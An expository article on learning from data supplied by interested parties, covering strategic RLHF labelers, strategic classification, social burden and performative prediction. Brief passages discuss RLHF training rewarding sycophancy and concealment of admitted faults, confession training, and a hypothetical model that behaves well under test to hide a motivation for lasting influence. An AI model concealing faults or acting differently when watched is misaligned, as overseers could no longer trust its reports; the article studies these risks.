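# Learning from data reported by parties with a stake in the outcome

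## Who reports the data and what they stand to gain

Machine-learning systems depend on data that somebody supplies. Loan applicants fill in forms, paid labelers choose between two answers from a chatbot, users leave ratings, and language models score the work of other language models. The supplier often gains if the learner (whoever fits a model or forms a judgement from the data) reaches one conclusion rather than another. Researchers in machine learning and economics study what a learner can still find out from such data, and which rules for collecting and using it make honest reporting the supplier's best option.

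Suppose a company trains a chatbot on the judgements of two labelers who disagree on a contested question. The chatbot can give a balanced answer or one that leans towards the first labeler's view. The balanced answer is worth 1/2 to each labeler, while the leaning answer is worth 3/4 to the first and nothing to the second. A learner that adds up the reported values picks the balanced answer, which totals 1 against 3/4 for the leaning answer. But the first labeler can pretend that any mention of the opposing view bothers him and report that the balanced answer is worth nothing to him. The totals are then 1/2 and 3/4, so the learner picks the leaning answer. The first labeler does prefer that answer, and lies only about how much. The numbers come from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), whose proof does not specify what the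 two answers say.

### What an interested party can distort

An *interested party*, such as the first labeler, is a person, firm or model that supplies data and gains if the learner reaches a particular conclusion. Such a party may alter its own features, which are the facts about itself that the learner will use to decide. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) gives the examples of people who open extra credit accounts before they apply for a loan and pupils who change schools to raise their class rank. In the usual model, a person with true features $x$ presents the features $\hat{x}$ that maximise the value of the resulting decision minus the cost of moving from $x$ to $\hat{x}$. The cost limits how far anyone moves. *Strategic classification* is the study of classifiers whose subjects behave this way. Goodhart's law, that a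 measure loses its worth once people aim at it, is an informal version of the same idea. Some changes are welcome, though, as when a pupil studies harder and changes both the score and the ability behind it.

A party can also distort its labels or ratings of other things. The fashion chain Zara forecasts demand partly from what its store managers report. Popular items are scarce, so managers who want more of them have reason to inflate their requests, and *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) points to ample evidence that many did. The effort or expense of altering features limits how far parties do it, but reporting a false number takes almost none. A party can also skew a ranking with sincere votes. Public leaderboards rank chatbots by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes a supporter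 who submits only the kind of prompt on which the favoured model usually does well, then always votes for the better answer.

Finally, a party may misdescribe its own conduct, as when a developer reports on the safety of its own product or a language model reports whether it followed its instructions. OpenAI has trained models to produce a *confession*, a separate output that describes how far the main answer broke the instructions. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well the model did the task. This kind of report is the hardest for the learner to check. A bank can ask for payslips and a second labeler can rate the same answer, but the party describing its own conduct may be the only one that knows what happened.

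### Noise, sabotage and strategy

Chen and colleagues place strategic misreporting between two older models of bad data. In one, errors arise by chance, as when a tired labeler clicks the wrong button. In the other, an adversary plants errors to ruin the result. A strategic party introduces errors only where they raise its own payoff.

The cases differ in what the errors depend on. Chance errors don't depend on payoffs, so the learner can only gather more data and let the errors average out. An adversary wants the learner to fail, and no rule that makes real use of its data can give it a reason to be honest. Researchers who study corrupted feedback therefore assume that the adversary controls a limited fraction of the sample, and they bound the damage it can do. A strategic party lies only when it gains from lying, so the learner can get honest data by changing the rule to remove that gain.

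That advantage lies in the motive, and the harm can still be just as great. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one strategic labeler, for an arbitrarily small gain, lowers the chatbot's average value to all labelers from nearly the maximum to nearly zero.

Real labels also contain errors that fit none of these descriptions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labelers have no opinion on the question they are asked and make one up on the spot. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that the resulting inconsistency is biased in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent labelers, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. More data will not average out such errors, and better incentives may not reduce them either. Because these errors occur, bias in the labels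 is by itself poor evidence that anyone was pursuing an interest.

Two labelers rate an answer from 0 to 10, and each wants the final rating to be as close as possible to their own opinion. Their opinions are 8 and 6. If the learner takes the mean, honest reports give 7. A party's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given the published rule and what the others do. If the second labeler honestly reports 6, the first labeler's best response is 10, which moves the mean to 8. The second labeler's best response to 10 is 2, which moves the mean to 6. The first labeler can't go above 10, so neither has a reason to change their report again. The learner now sees ratings that are 8 points apart, although the labelers' opinions differ by only 2.

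Suppose the learner instead takes the lower of the two ratings. A labeler whose opinion is the lower number gets exactly the rating they want. A labeler whose opinion is above the other's report can change the result by misreporting, but only by pushing it down, further from what they want. The rule is therefore *strategyproof*, meaning that no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. With more labelers, taking the median is also strategyproof. When the number of labelers is even, Chen and colleagues let the median be either the lower or the upper of the two middle values, but not their average, which would again give labelers a reason to lie. With two labelers, choosing the lower value gives the rule above.

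Learners often have to settle for a property weaker than strategyproofness. A scheme is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that honesty is best for each party if the others are honest. Suppose a learner pays two labelers whenever they agree on whether an answer contains an error, and each labeler expects the other to have noticed the same things. Each then does best to report honestly if the other does. But if one labeler marks everything "no error" without reading, the other does best to copy, so the scheme is incentive compatible but not strategyproof.

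Both properties depend on what the parties want. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the median is safe only if a labeler's sole aim is to bring the median closer to their own true rating. A labeler who works for a competitor and wants a rating of 0 regardless of quality will report 0, and a strategyproof rule will record that preference accurately. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the label was for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes labelers who stand in for the designers' own judgement, labelers who supply evidence about some fact, and labelers who have authority to decide because they represent the public. The competitor's employee has reported a sincere preference, which is all the learner needs if labelers have authority, but has misled the learner about the answer if labelers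 are meant to supply evidence.

### Kinds of stake

The labeler in the opening case prefers one trained model to another. Kleine Buening and colleagues build their theory on this stake. Their labelers care about the chatbot that training produces, and about the intermediate estimates only because they affect that chatbot. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends the concern to ordinary users and to red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults.

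Paid labelers have a different interest. A labeler who earns a fixed sum per item gains by working fast and staying in the pool, and may not care at all what the chatbot ends up saying. What matters to them is how the developer judges their work. Coyne notes that developers commonly check labels against "gold" labels they wrote themselves or against other workers' labels. The labeler therefore profits from choosing the label that will pass the check, which may not be the one they would choose after careful thought. Unpaid users have no wage to protect, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that most work on incentives for labelers assumes contracted professionals and does not carry over to unpaid users.

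Other parties want approval or a rank. The loan applicant wants a yes, and the developer wants first place on the leaderboard.

The size of the stake matters as much as its kind. Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, study a party that sees a private dataset and sends the learner a report that costs nothing and that the learner cannot check. Say that the best setting of the model, given the true data, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the party would like it higher by a fixed amount $b$. Let the party report only "low" or "high", with the boundary at $t$. The learner answers "low" with the midpoint $t/2$ and "high" with the midpoint $(1+t)/2$. A party exactly at the boundary must find the two answers equally good, so its wish, $t+b$, lies halfway between them:

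$$t + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2} + \frac{1+t}{2}\right), \quad\text{which gives}\quad t = \frac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

The boundary lies above zero only if $b$ is below 1/4. With a larger conflict, everybody says "high", so the word carries no information and the learner has only what it knew before. Aryal and colleagues assume that the learner knows $b$, so it is never fooled in this model. A learner that underestimates the conflict can be fooled.

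### How reports become a reward

Many of the reports that shape a chatbot enter through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people's comparisons favour. Labelers see a prompt $x$ and two answers, and choose one. The developer combines the choices and fits a *reward model*, which gives every possible answer a score $r(x,y)$. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write as

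$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here the left side is the probability that a labeler prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The developer picks the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Training then adjusts the chatbot's *policy*, the probability with which it gives each answer, to earn a high reward without straying far from the original model. In the ideal case the new policy is

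$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards reward.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first labeler from the opening case chooses the leaning answer 56% of the time if he labels honestly and 68% if he labels according to his pretended tastes. The second labeler chooses it 38% of the time. The first labeler's pretence therefore raises the answer's share in the pooled data from 47% to 53%, and the reward model comes to prefer it. If the base model gave both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 20, the trained chatbot gives the leaning answer 91% of the time instead of 8%. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that optimising strongly for reward turns small errors in the scores into large shifts in behaviour. The first labeler gains his influence by changing how often he chooses the leaning answer.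 *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that RLHF approaches a strategyproof vote in the limit where labelers can misstate only which answer they prefer.

Interested parties can also influence the data at other points. Whoever writes the prompts decides which comparisons take place. Halpern and colleagues show that, when there are more than two answers, an idealised reward model ranks them by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative, a voting rule known as the Borda count. A labeler can therefore lower the rank of a strong rival to their preferred answer by voting for unpopular answers over it. Developers also increasingly replace labelers with judge models, which are language models that score other models' output. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the preferences in the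 data then come from the judge's training or the developer's written principles rather than from a sample of people.

A language model that supplies a report has no wage and perhaps no wishes, so its "stake" needs a definition of its own. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, provide the means. Let $g$ measure some behaviour, for instance 1 if an answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it does not. For the ideal policy above, they prove that

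$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right),$$

where $Z$ is a positive constant for each prompt. Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when, among the base model's answers, it goes together with the exponentially weighted reward. Nothing in the equation refers to wanting. A model thus has a stake in a report when reward in training favours that report over the alternatives, whether or not the model wants anything. If one reward covers both a task and the model's account of it, and graders mark down admitted faults, concealment goes together with reward and training strengthens it. A separate reward for honest confessions is meant to break that link, and can do so only as far as the grader can tell an honest confession from a false one.

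The forum post *Models Don't Get Reward* makes a similar point without the algebra. In basic reinforcement learning, developers score a model's actions afterwards and change its parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. The model doesn't receive the reward as a dog receives a biscuit. Commenters objected that in many systems part of the network learns to predict the reward, so the model does get information about it. This dispute matters little for reports like those in training, but it matters more elsewhere. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a "motivation" as a way to predict behaviour, without making claims about how the model works internally, and different motivations that fit the same training record can lead to different behaviour later. If a test offered a high reward for open misbehaviour, a model that seeks reward would misbehave, while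 one that seeks lasting influence would behave well to hide its motivation.

### What proofs, experiments and field records can show

A proof holds for every case that meets its assumptions, including untested ones, but it cannot show that real parties meet those assumptions. Podimata reports that most work on altered features assumes people know the decision rule and respond to it optimally, although in practice they seldom have full information about it.

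In an experiment, researchers can assign the stake at random and record the truth, so they can count false reports and attribute them to the stake. Shapira and colleagues do something similar with models by injecting a known bias into preference data and measuring how the learned reward shifts. But both setups are artificial. A participant who can win a small bonus in one sitting may behave very differently from a firm whose revenue depends on a ranking, and a bias that researchers inject may be cruder than one that labelers already have.

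Records from running systems contain reports from experienced people with real stakes, but usually lack the true values needed to check those reports. An inflated request from a Zara manager, for example, could reflect either optimism or self-interest. When the truth becomes known later, as when a borrower repays or defaults, an investigator can at least measure the error and check whether it grows with the stake. This isn't possible for a labeler's preference between two chatbot answers, because no later outcome shows whether the reported preference was accurate.

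## Guarantees when people alter what a classifier sees

Pupils from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to help choose its pupils. Parents who learn of this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a model of what a learner can still achieve when people know its rule. In the model, whether a published classifier becomes useless depends on how hard it is for people to change what it sees. A strict reading of Goodhart's law would make any published classifier useless.

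### The game of Jury and Contestant

In this game, Jury is the learner and Contestant is the person it judges. A rule $h$ gives each person's true label, +1 if qualified and −1 if not.

1. Jury publishes a classifier $f$, which gives +1 or −1 to every possible set of features.
2. Contestant, whose true features are $x$, sees $f$ and may present $y$ instead, at a cost $c(x,y)$.
3. Contestant receives $f(y) - c(x,y)$. Jury succeeds if $f(y) = h(x)$, so it wants the label that goes with the original features.

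Going from rejection to acceptance lifts Contestant's payoff from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. Contestant therefore moves only if Jury would otherwise reject them and some accepted $y$ costs less than 2 to reach, and then picks the cheapest. Jury commits first and can plan for this. The *strategic maximum* is the highest accuracy that any published classifier can reach when Contestant's best response to it is $\Delta(x)$:

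$$\mathrm{OPT} = \max_f \Pr\big[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\big].$$

Take a score from 0 to 100, with people spread evenly over it, and say that a true score of 70 or more makes someone qualified. Each extra point costs 0.1, so acceptance is worth a climb of just under 20 points. If Jury publishes the obvious cutoff of 70, everyone above 50 gets in, including the fifth of the population between 50 and 70 who are unqualified. If it publishes 90, only people above 70 find the climb worthwhile, and Jury sorts everyone correctly. (Someone at exactly 70 would break even and stay put, which Jury can fix by setting the cutoff a hair lower.)

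The score still works after it is published here because each point costs a lot to gain. If a point costs 0.05, people can raise their scores by 40 points, and Jury would need a cutoff of 110 to admit only qualified people. Its best available cutoff is 100, which admits everyone above 60 and gets 10% of people wrong. If a point costs 0.01, anybody can reach any score, so every cutoff admits everyone. Jury then does best by rejecting everyone, which is correct for the 70% who are unqualified. Goodhart's law describes this last case well but overstates the damage in the other two.

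### When Jury can find a good classifier

Jury usually has to learn $h$ from examples. Hardt and colleagues show that it can do so efficiently if the cost is *separable*, which means that it has the form

$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\},$$

with some free option always available. One term depends only on where a person ends up and the other only on where they start. The scores fit, with both functions equal to 0.1 times the score, and so do the books, since going from 50 to 100 costs the price of fifty books.

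Separability reduces Jury's problem to one dimension. Let $y$ be the point with the lowest $c_2$ among those a classifier accepts. Anyone willing to move to some accepted point is also willing to move to $y$, so accepting other points with a higher $c_2$ lets in nobody new. Jury can therefore consider only classifiers that accept everything above some threshold on $c_2$. The algorithm takes labelled examples, works out who would be accepted at each candidate threshold, and keeps the threshold with the fewest errors.

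With high probability, this method comes within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the strategic maximum, and the examples and computing time it needs grow polynomially as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. This holds even when $h$ is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn, because the changes people make to their features obscure the fine detail of $h$, and Jury could not have used that detail.

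For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. It stays hard even when Jury knows everyone's true label and the cost behaves like an ordinary distance. Accepting one point may let in a qualified neighbour and several unqualified ones, and under general costs these side effects depend on one another. The theorem shows only that it is hard to get within a margin of the optimum that shrinks as the population grows. It leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could always get within, say, 1% of the optimum. Costs that are the minimum of $k$ separable ones fall between the two cases. The method still works for them, but its running time grows exponentially with $k$.

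Hardt and colleagues also tried the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They chose a cost function by judgement, simulated how spammers would respond, and gave the algorithm a distorted version of the costs. The algorithm beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little. Because the responses were simulated, the test supports robustness to wrong costs but not the assumption that real spammers best-respond.

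### Who pays for accuracy

The cutoff of 90 makes no errors, but someone with a true score of 75 must now incur a cost of 1.5 to be accepted, even though they are qualified. This loss does not reduce Jury's payoff. As *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out, manipulation harms the learner only when the person is truly unqualified. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) therefore measures the *social burden*, the average cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted. For the scores above, the social burden is as follows.

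| Published cutoff | True scores admitted | People misjudged | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | above 50 | 20% | 0 |
| 80 | above 60 | 10% | 0.17 |
| 90 | above 70 | 0% | 0.67 |

Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. They assume that features indicating a better chance of being qualified are harder to reach, and that moving to worse ones takes no effort. The naive cutoff is the one that would be best if nobody gamed. Under these assumptions, any classifier more accurate than the naive cutoff also imposes a higher burden. They conclude that an institution should choose somewhere between the extremes. In the table, moving from 70 to 80 removes half the errors while imposing a quarter of the burden.

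The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose a second group has the same spread of true scores, but raising a score costs its members 0.2 a point because they have less money for tutoring. Its burden is twice the first group's at every cutoff, so the gap between their burdens grows from 0 at a cutoff of 70 to 0.67 at 90. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap also widens as the cutoff rises when costs are equal but the qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. They found this difference in 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans generally had lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. They had to assume what it costs to raise a score, so they could not measure the size of the gap from the data.

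Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, look at errors as well as costs. Members of the second group can raise their scores by just under 10 points, so a cutoff of 80 sorts them correctly, while the first group needs a cutoff of 90. Jury can rarely set separate cutoffs by group, especially where the law protects the group. At a common cutoff of 85, it admits unqualified members of the first group with true scores from 65 to 70 and rejects qualified members of the second with true scores from 70 to 75. Hu and colleagues prove that errors favor the first group at every cutoff worth considering, even if Jury knows both groups' costs and true labels exactly. The perfect sorting at 90 therefore depended on everyone facing the same costs.

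Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidising the second group leaves both groups worse off. This can happen with the scores. Suppose Jury starts with a cutoff of 80, and a subsidy then lowers the second group's cost to 0.1 a point. Jury can now classify both groups correctly with a cutoff of 90, so it raises the cutoff to that level. A second-group member with a true score of 75 used to pay 1 for five points and now pays 1.5 for fifteen. In the first group, some people pay more and others lose their place.

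### Gaming and improvement

All of this assumes that climbing changes only the score. If people climb by studying instead, someone who goes from 55 to 70 becomes as qualified as someone who started at 70. The cutoff of 70 then makes no errors and leaves half the population qualified, whereas a cutoff of 90 would leave only 30% qualified.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference by asking what happens to the true label $Y$ when people respond to a classifier $f$:

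$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after people respond to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

If $I(f)$ is positive, the classifier encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Skilled programmers may contribute more, or contributing may make people skilled. The company's records could look the same either way, but rewarding contributions produces better programmers only in the second case.

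Miller and colleagues show that a classifier can encourage people to improve even if it uses none of the features that cause the outcome. Their example looks only at a symptom of the true label, but changing the cause and the symptom together is easier than faking the symptom alone. To tell whether a classifier encourages improvement, its designer therefore needs to know both what causes the outcome and how hard each change is to make.

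Their main theorem shows that a procedure for finding classifiers that encourage improvement could also be used to find the direction of causal links. Given any data and any costs, the procedure must either find such a classifier or correctly report that none exists. Suppose two variables have a direct causal link, one is treated as the label, and people can change only the other. The procedure will find a classifier if the changeable variable causes the label, and report that none exists if the label causes the changeable variable. (The proof assumes that some change to a cause can always raise its effect.) Running the procedure once per link would therefore reveal the direction of every link, which generally cannot be learned from observational data alone.

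Miller and colleagues add that this doesn't prove the task impossible, since a learner can discover causes by intervening. The company could pay a random half of its trainees to contribute to open-source projects and test everyone's skill a year later. But it can't avoid having to work out what causes skill. The same argument applies to the costs in the theorem on social burden, because nobody can say which changes raise a person's prospects without knowing what produces the outcome. Later researchers often assume part of the causal structure. According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), some have instead used the published classifiers as a kind of experiment, but only for predicting numbers, not for yes-or-no decisions.

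### People who respond imperfectly

The cutoff of 90 also relies on people knowing the rule and raising their scores exactly as far as is worthwhile for them. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that conclusions drawn from this assumption are brittle. If the assumption held, nobody would show a score between 70 and 90, and many people would show a score of exactly 90.

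Real score distributions seldom jump at a cutoff like that. American credit scores from 2003 run smoothly through 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, although lenders also use other cutoffs and other information. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, and participants in a Kenyan field experiment responded erratically even when they could read the rule. New York's high school exit exams are an exception. Scores jumped at the pass marks because teachers were raising those that fell just short, and the jumps disappeared after the authorities reformed grading in 2012. The teachers knew the rule and controlled the score, unlike the pupils, who had only the usual imperfect control over how well they did.

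A few people who never respond are enough to upset the theory. Suppose Jury keeps refitting its cutoff to the scores it sees. At a cutoff of 90, the only people still showing scores between 70 and 90 are those who never alter them. All of them are qualified, so Jury drops the cutoff to 70, the gaming resumes, and the cutoff climbs again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, for a single score, no stable cutoff exists when any fraction of people, however small, ignores the rule and the rest best-respond perfectly. (Performative prediction, the subject of the next section, deals with such feedback in general.)

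Assuming perfect rationality also pushes the cutoff too high. If three quarters of people never alter their scores, a cutoff of 90 misclassifies 15% of the population, compared with 5% for a cutoff of 70. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider all models in which nobody puts more into gaming than acceptance is worth to them and a lower cutoff never hurts anyone's chances. Under mild conditions, assuming perfect rationality leads to the highest cutoff of any of these models, and therefore the highest social burden.

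They propose instead that each person best-responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule, with the error drawn at random. Some people then stop short of the cutoff and others overshoot, so the crowd at the cutoff and the gap below it both disappear. Stable cutoffs exist again, even if some people ignore the rule, and the best cutoff imposes a strictly lower burden when the cost is proportional to the distance. The smooth distributions fit this model, but they would fit many other kinds of imperfection too. The New York case suggests that the right assumption depends on the party. A firm that can query a classifier thousands of times may resemble the teachers more than the pupils, so perfect best response could be the safer assumption for it.

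### Learning without knowing the costs

In the original game, Jury knows what every change costs, but this does not guarantee that it can learn from a finite number of examples. The *VC dimension* of a set of candidate rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. If people change nothing, the set is learnable exactly when this number is finite. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026), Filmus, Moran and colleagues build a set with a VC dimension of 1 that becomes unlearnable once people can move a fixed distance along a line.

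The construction has one rule for every subset of the numbers 1 to $n$. Each rule accepts one point just beyond each number in its subset, using a tiny offset that no other rule uses. No two rules accept the same point, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. Suppose there is a person a third of a unit beyond each number, and everyone can move up to a third of a unit. Each person can then reach any point a rule accepts just beyond their own number, so each rule admits exactly the people whose numbers are in its subset. The rules can therefore label the $n$ people in every possible way, and $n$ can be as large as we like.

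Filmus and colleagues then prove that learnability returns if both the rules and the possible moves can be described using only arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This covers linear classifiers, neural networks with common activation functions and many distance-based costs. The bad cases are therefore unlikely to arise in practice, but running Jury still requires knowing which moves each person can make.

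Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, relax that requirement. They draw the possible moves as a graph, with an arrow from each point to every point that a person there can reach, and at most $k$ arrows leaving any point. The learner does not know the graph, only that it belongs to a finite list $\mathcal{G}$. If some rule and some graph on the list fit the data perfectly, then, up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs no more than about

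$$\frac{d\log k + k\log|\mathcal{G}|}{\varepsilon}$$

examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the rules and $\varepsilon$ the error it will tolerate. Going from a thousand candidate graphs to a million only doubles the second term. A graph with arrows everywhere would be consistent with any move the learner sees, so the algorithm favours graphs with few arrows.

These terms favor the learner, which during training receives each person's true label and their features before and after any change. The guarantee weakens if the list omits the true graph, perhaps because a lender has overlooked a way to raise credit scores. It then limits the error only to about $k$ times the best achievable from the list.

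Not all later work goes this far. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) still gives the algorithm access to the cost of manipulation. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) drops a different assumption, that people can see the classifier, and notes that they will still try to game it. Hardt and colleagues had already warned against relying on secrecy, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

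### Honest labels first, gaming afterwards

The most important assumption for overseeing AI systems concerns the training data. In the game of Hardt and colleagues, Jury learns from pairs $(x, h(x))$, a person's unaltered features and their true label. People alter their features only after Jury publishes its classifier. Cohen and colleagues let the learner see altered features in training, but the labels are still true.

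Content filters fit this pattern fairly well. A developer can collect messages written before the filter existed and have its own staff label them. Senders then adapt, but doing so costs them money, since a fraudulent message without its link earns nothing. An automated grader also fits if disinterested experts scored its training answers and the pupils who wrote those answers didn't know about the grader.

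The theorems do not carry over directly when the grader's scores serve as the reward for training a model, because training does not penalize the model for each change to an answer. The closest equivalent is the penalty for diverging from the original model, which applies to the whole distribution of answers rather than to a move from $x$ to $y$.

Labels from interested labelers do not fit this model. Suppose a tutoring firm labels the test scores and marks everyone with 60 or more as qualified. Jury's algorithm will find that a cutoff of 80, once people have raised their scores to meet it, sorts them perfectly by those labels, and it will admit everyone whose original score was at least 60. The theorem still holds, but its $h$ is now the firm's. The firm paid nothing to move the line, and Jury can't protect itself by raising the cutoff because it no longer knows where the true line is.

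## Guarantees when deploying a model changes its data

A bank that refits its credit model every year learns from applicants who have already adapted to last year's model. In the original game of the previous section, Jury learns from data gathered before anyone sees its classifier and publishes only once. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that keeps retraining on data its own models have influenced.

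Their main tool is the *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that appears after the learner deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that this one produced, so retraining on those data gives the same model.

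Strategic classification is a special case. Each example drawn from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ consists of a randomly chosen person's features after their best response to the classifier, together with their true label. If the loss counts errors, the performatively optimal classifier is the one that reaches Jury's strategic maximum, such as the cutoff of 90 in the example with scores. The framework also covers cases without gaming. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a high interest rate, and the rate itself makes default more likely.

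### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the model forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is

$$\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X.$$

Here $\mu$ is the effect of the feature itself and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the outcome follows the forecast. The loss is the squared error.

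With $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$, a coin with $X=+1$ lands heads 70% of the time before anyone publishes a forecast, so ordinary learning gives $\theta=0.2$. Publishing that forecast raises the chance of heads to 74%. A learner that retrains moves to 0.24, then to 0.248, and converges to $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)=0.25$. The performative risk is $\tfrac14-2\mu\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)=0.333$.

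| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast of heads if $X=+1$ | Actual chance of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable point | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimum | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's forecast is off by more than six points, yet it has the lowest loss. It pushes the coin further from even odds, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. An overseer may not want this. If heads means that a borrower repays and $X=-1$ marks borrowers from a poor district, their chance of repaying is 30% with no forecast, 25% at the stable point and 23% at the optimum. (Forecasters paid for accuracy can have the same incentive, which the section on scores and payments takes up.)

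### When retraining settles

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which retraining converges. It uses three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data shift when the parameters move by one unit. The shift is the average distance that probability must travel to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- The loss is *strongly convex* if, as a function of the parameters, it curves upward everywhere at a rate of at least $\gamma$, like a bowl.
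- The loss is *smooth* if its slope changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the parameters or the data do.

If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any start. A change in the parameters shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon$ times that change, which alters the gradient of the loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$ times that change. Since the loss has curvature $\gamma$, its minimum moves by at most the change in gradient divided by $\gamma$. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For the coin, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2, and the distance falls from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

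Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is not met. If the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise, the data change abruptly at 1/2, no stable point exists, and retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. Without strong convexity, even a tiny sensitivity can prevent convergence. If the loss is linear in $\theta$, its minimum is always at one end of the allowed range, and in their example each retraining moves the model to the opposite end. They construct similar failures for losses that are not smooth and for sensitivities at or above $\gamma/\beta$.

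Jury's count of errors is neither smooth nor strongly convex, so the theorem does not cover the refitted cutoffs of the previous section, which cycled between 70 and 90. The problem there is the loss, not how strongly people respond to the cutoff. Even if everybody best-responds, moving the cutoff by one point moves the scores people show by only about 0.4 points on average.

A second theorem limits how far apart stable and optimal models can be. If the loss is strongly convex and changes at most $L_z$ times as fast as the data, then

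$$\|\theta_{\text{optimal}}-\theta_{\text{stable}}\| \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

With the coin's $\theta$ restricted to between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083.

### Stable models that perform badly

The bound can be too loose to be useful. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a problem in which the stable model is the worst one available. In one instance, the outcome is always $0.75\theta$, the loss is $-\theta z+\theta^2/2$ for outcome $z$, and $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. Each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so the model converges to 0. But the performative risk is $-\theta^2/4$, which is highest at 0. The bound places the best model within 1.5 of 0, but every allowed model is within 1 of 0.

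Here $\gamma/\beta$ is 1, so the sensitivity of 0.75 meets the condition of the convergence theorem. Miller and colleagues prove that, under a further condition on how the data respond, the performative risk is convex when the sensitivity is at most half of $\gamma/\beta$. A learner can then search for the optimum directly. When the sensitivity is between half of $\gamma/\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, retraining still converges but may lead to the worst model. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, whose opinions sound right only to the people around them.

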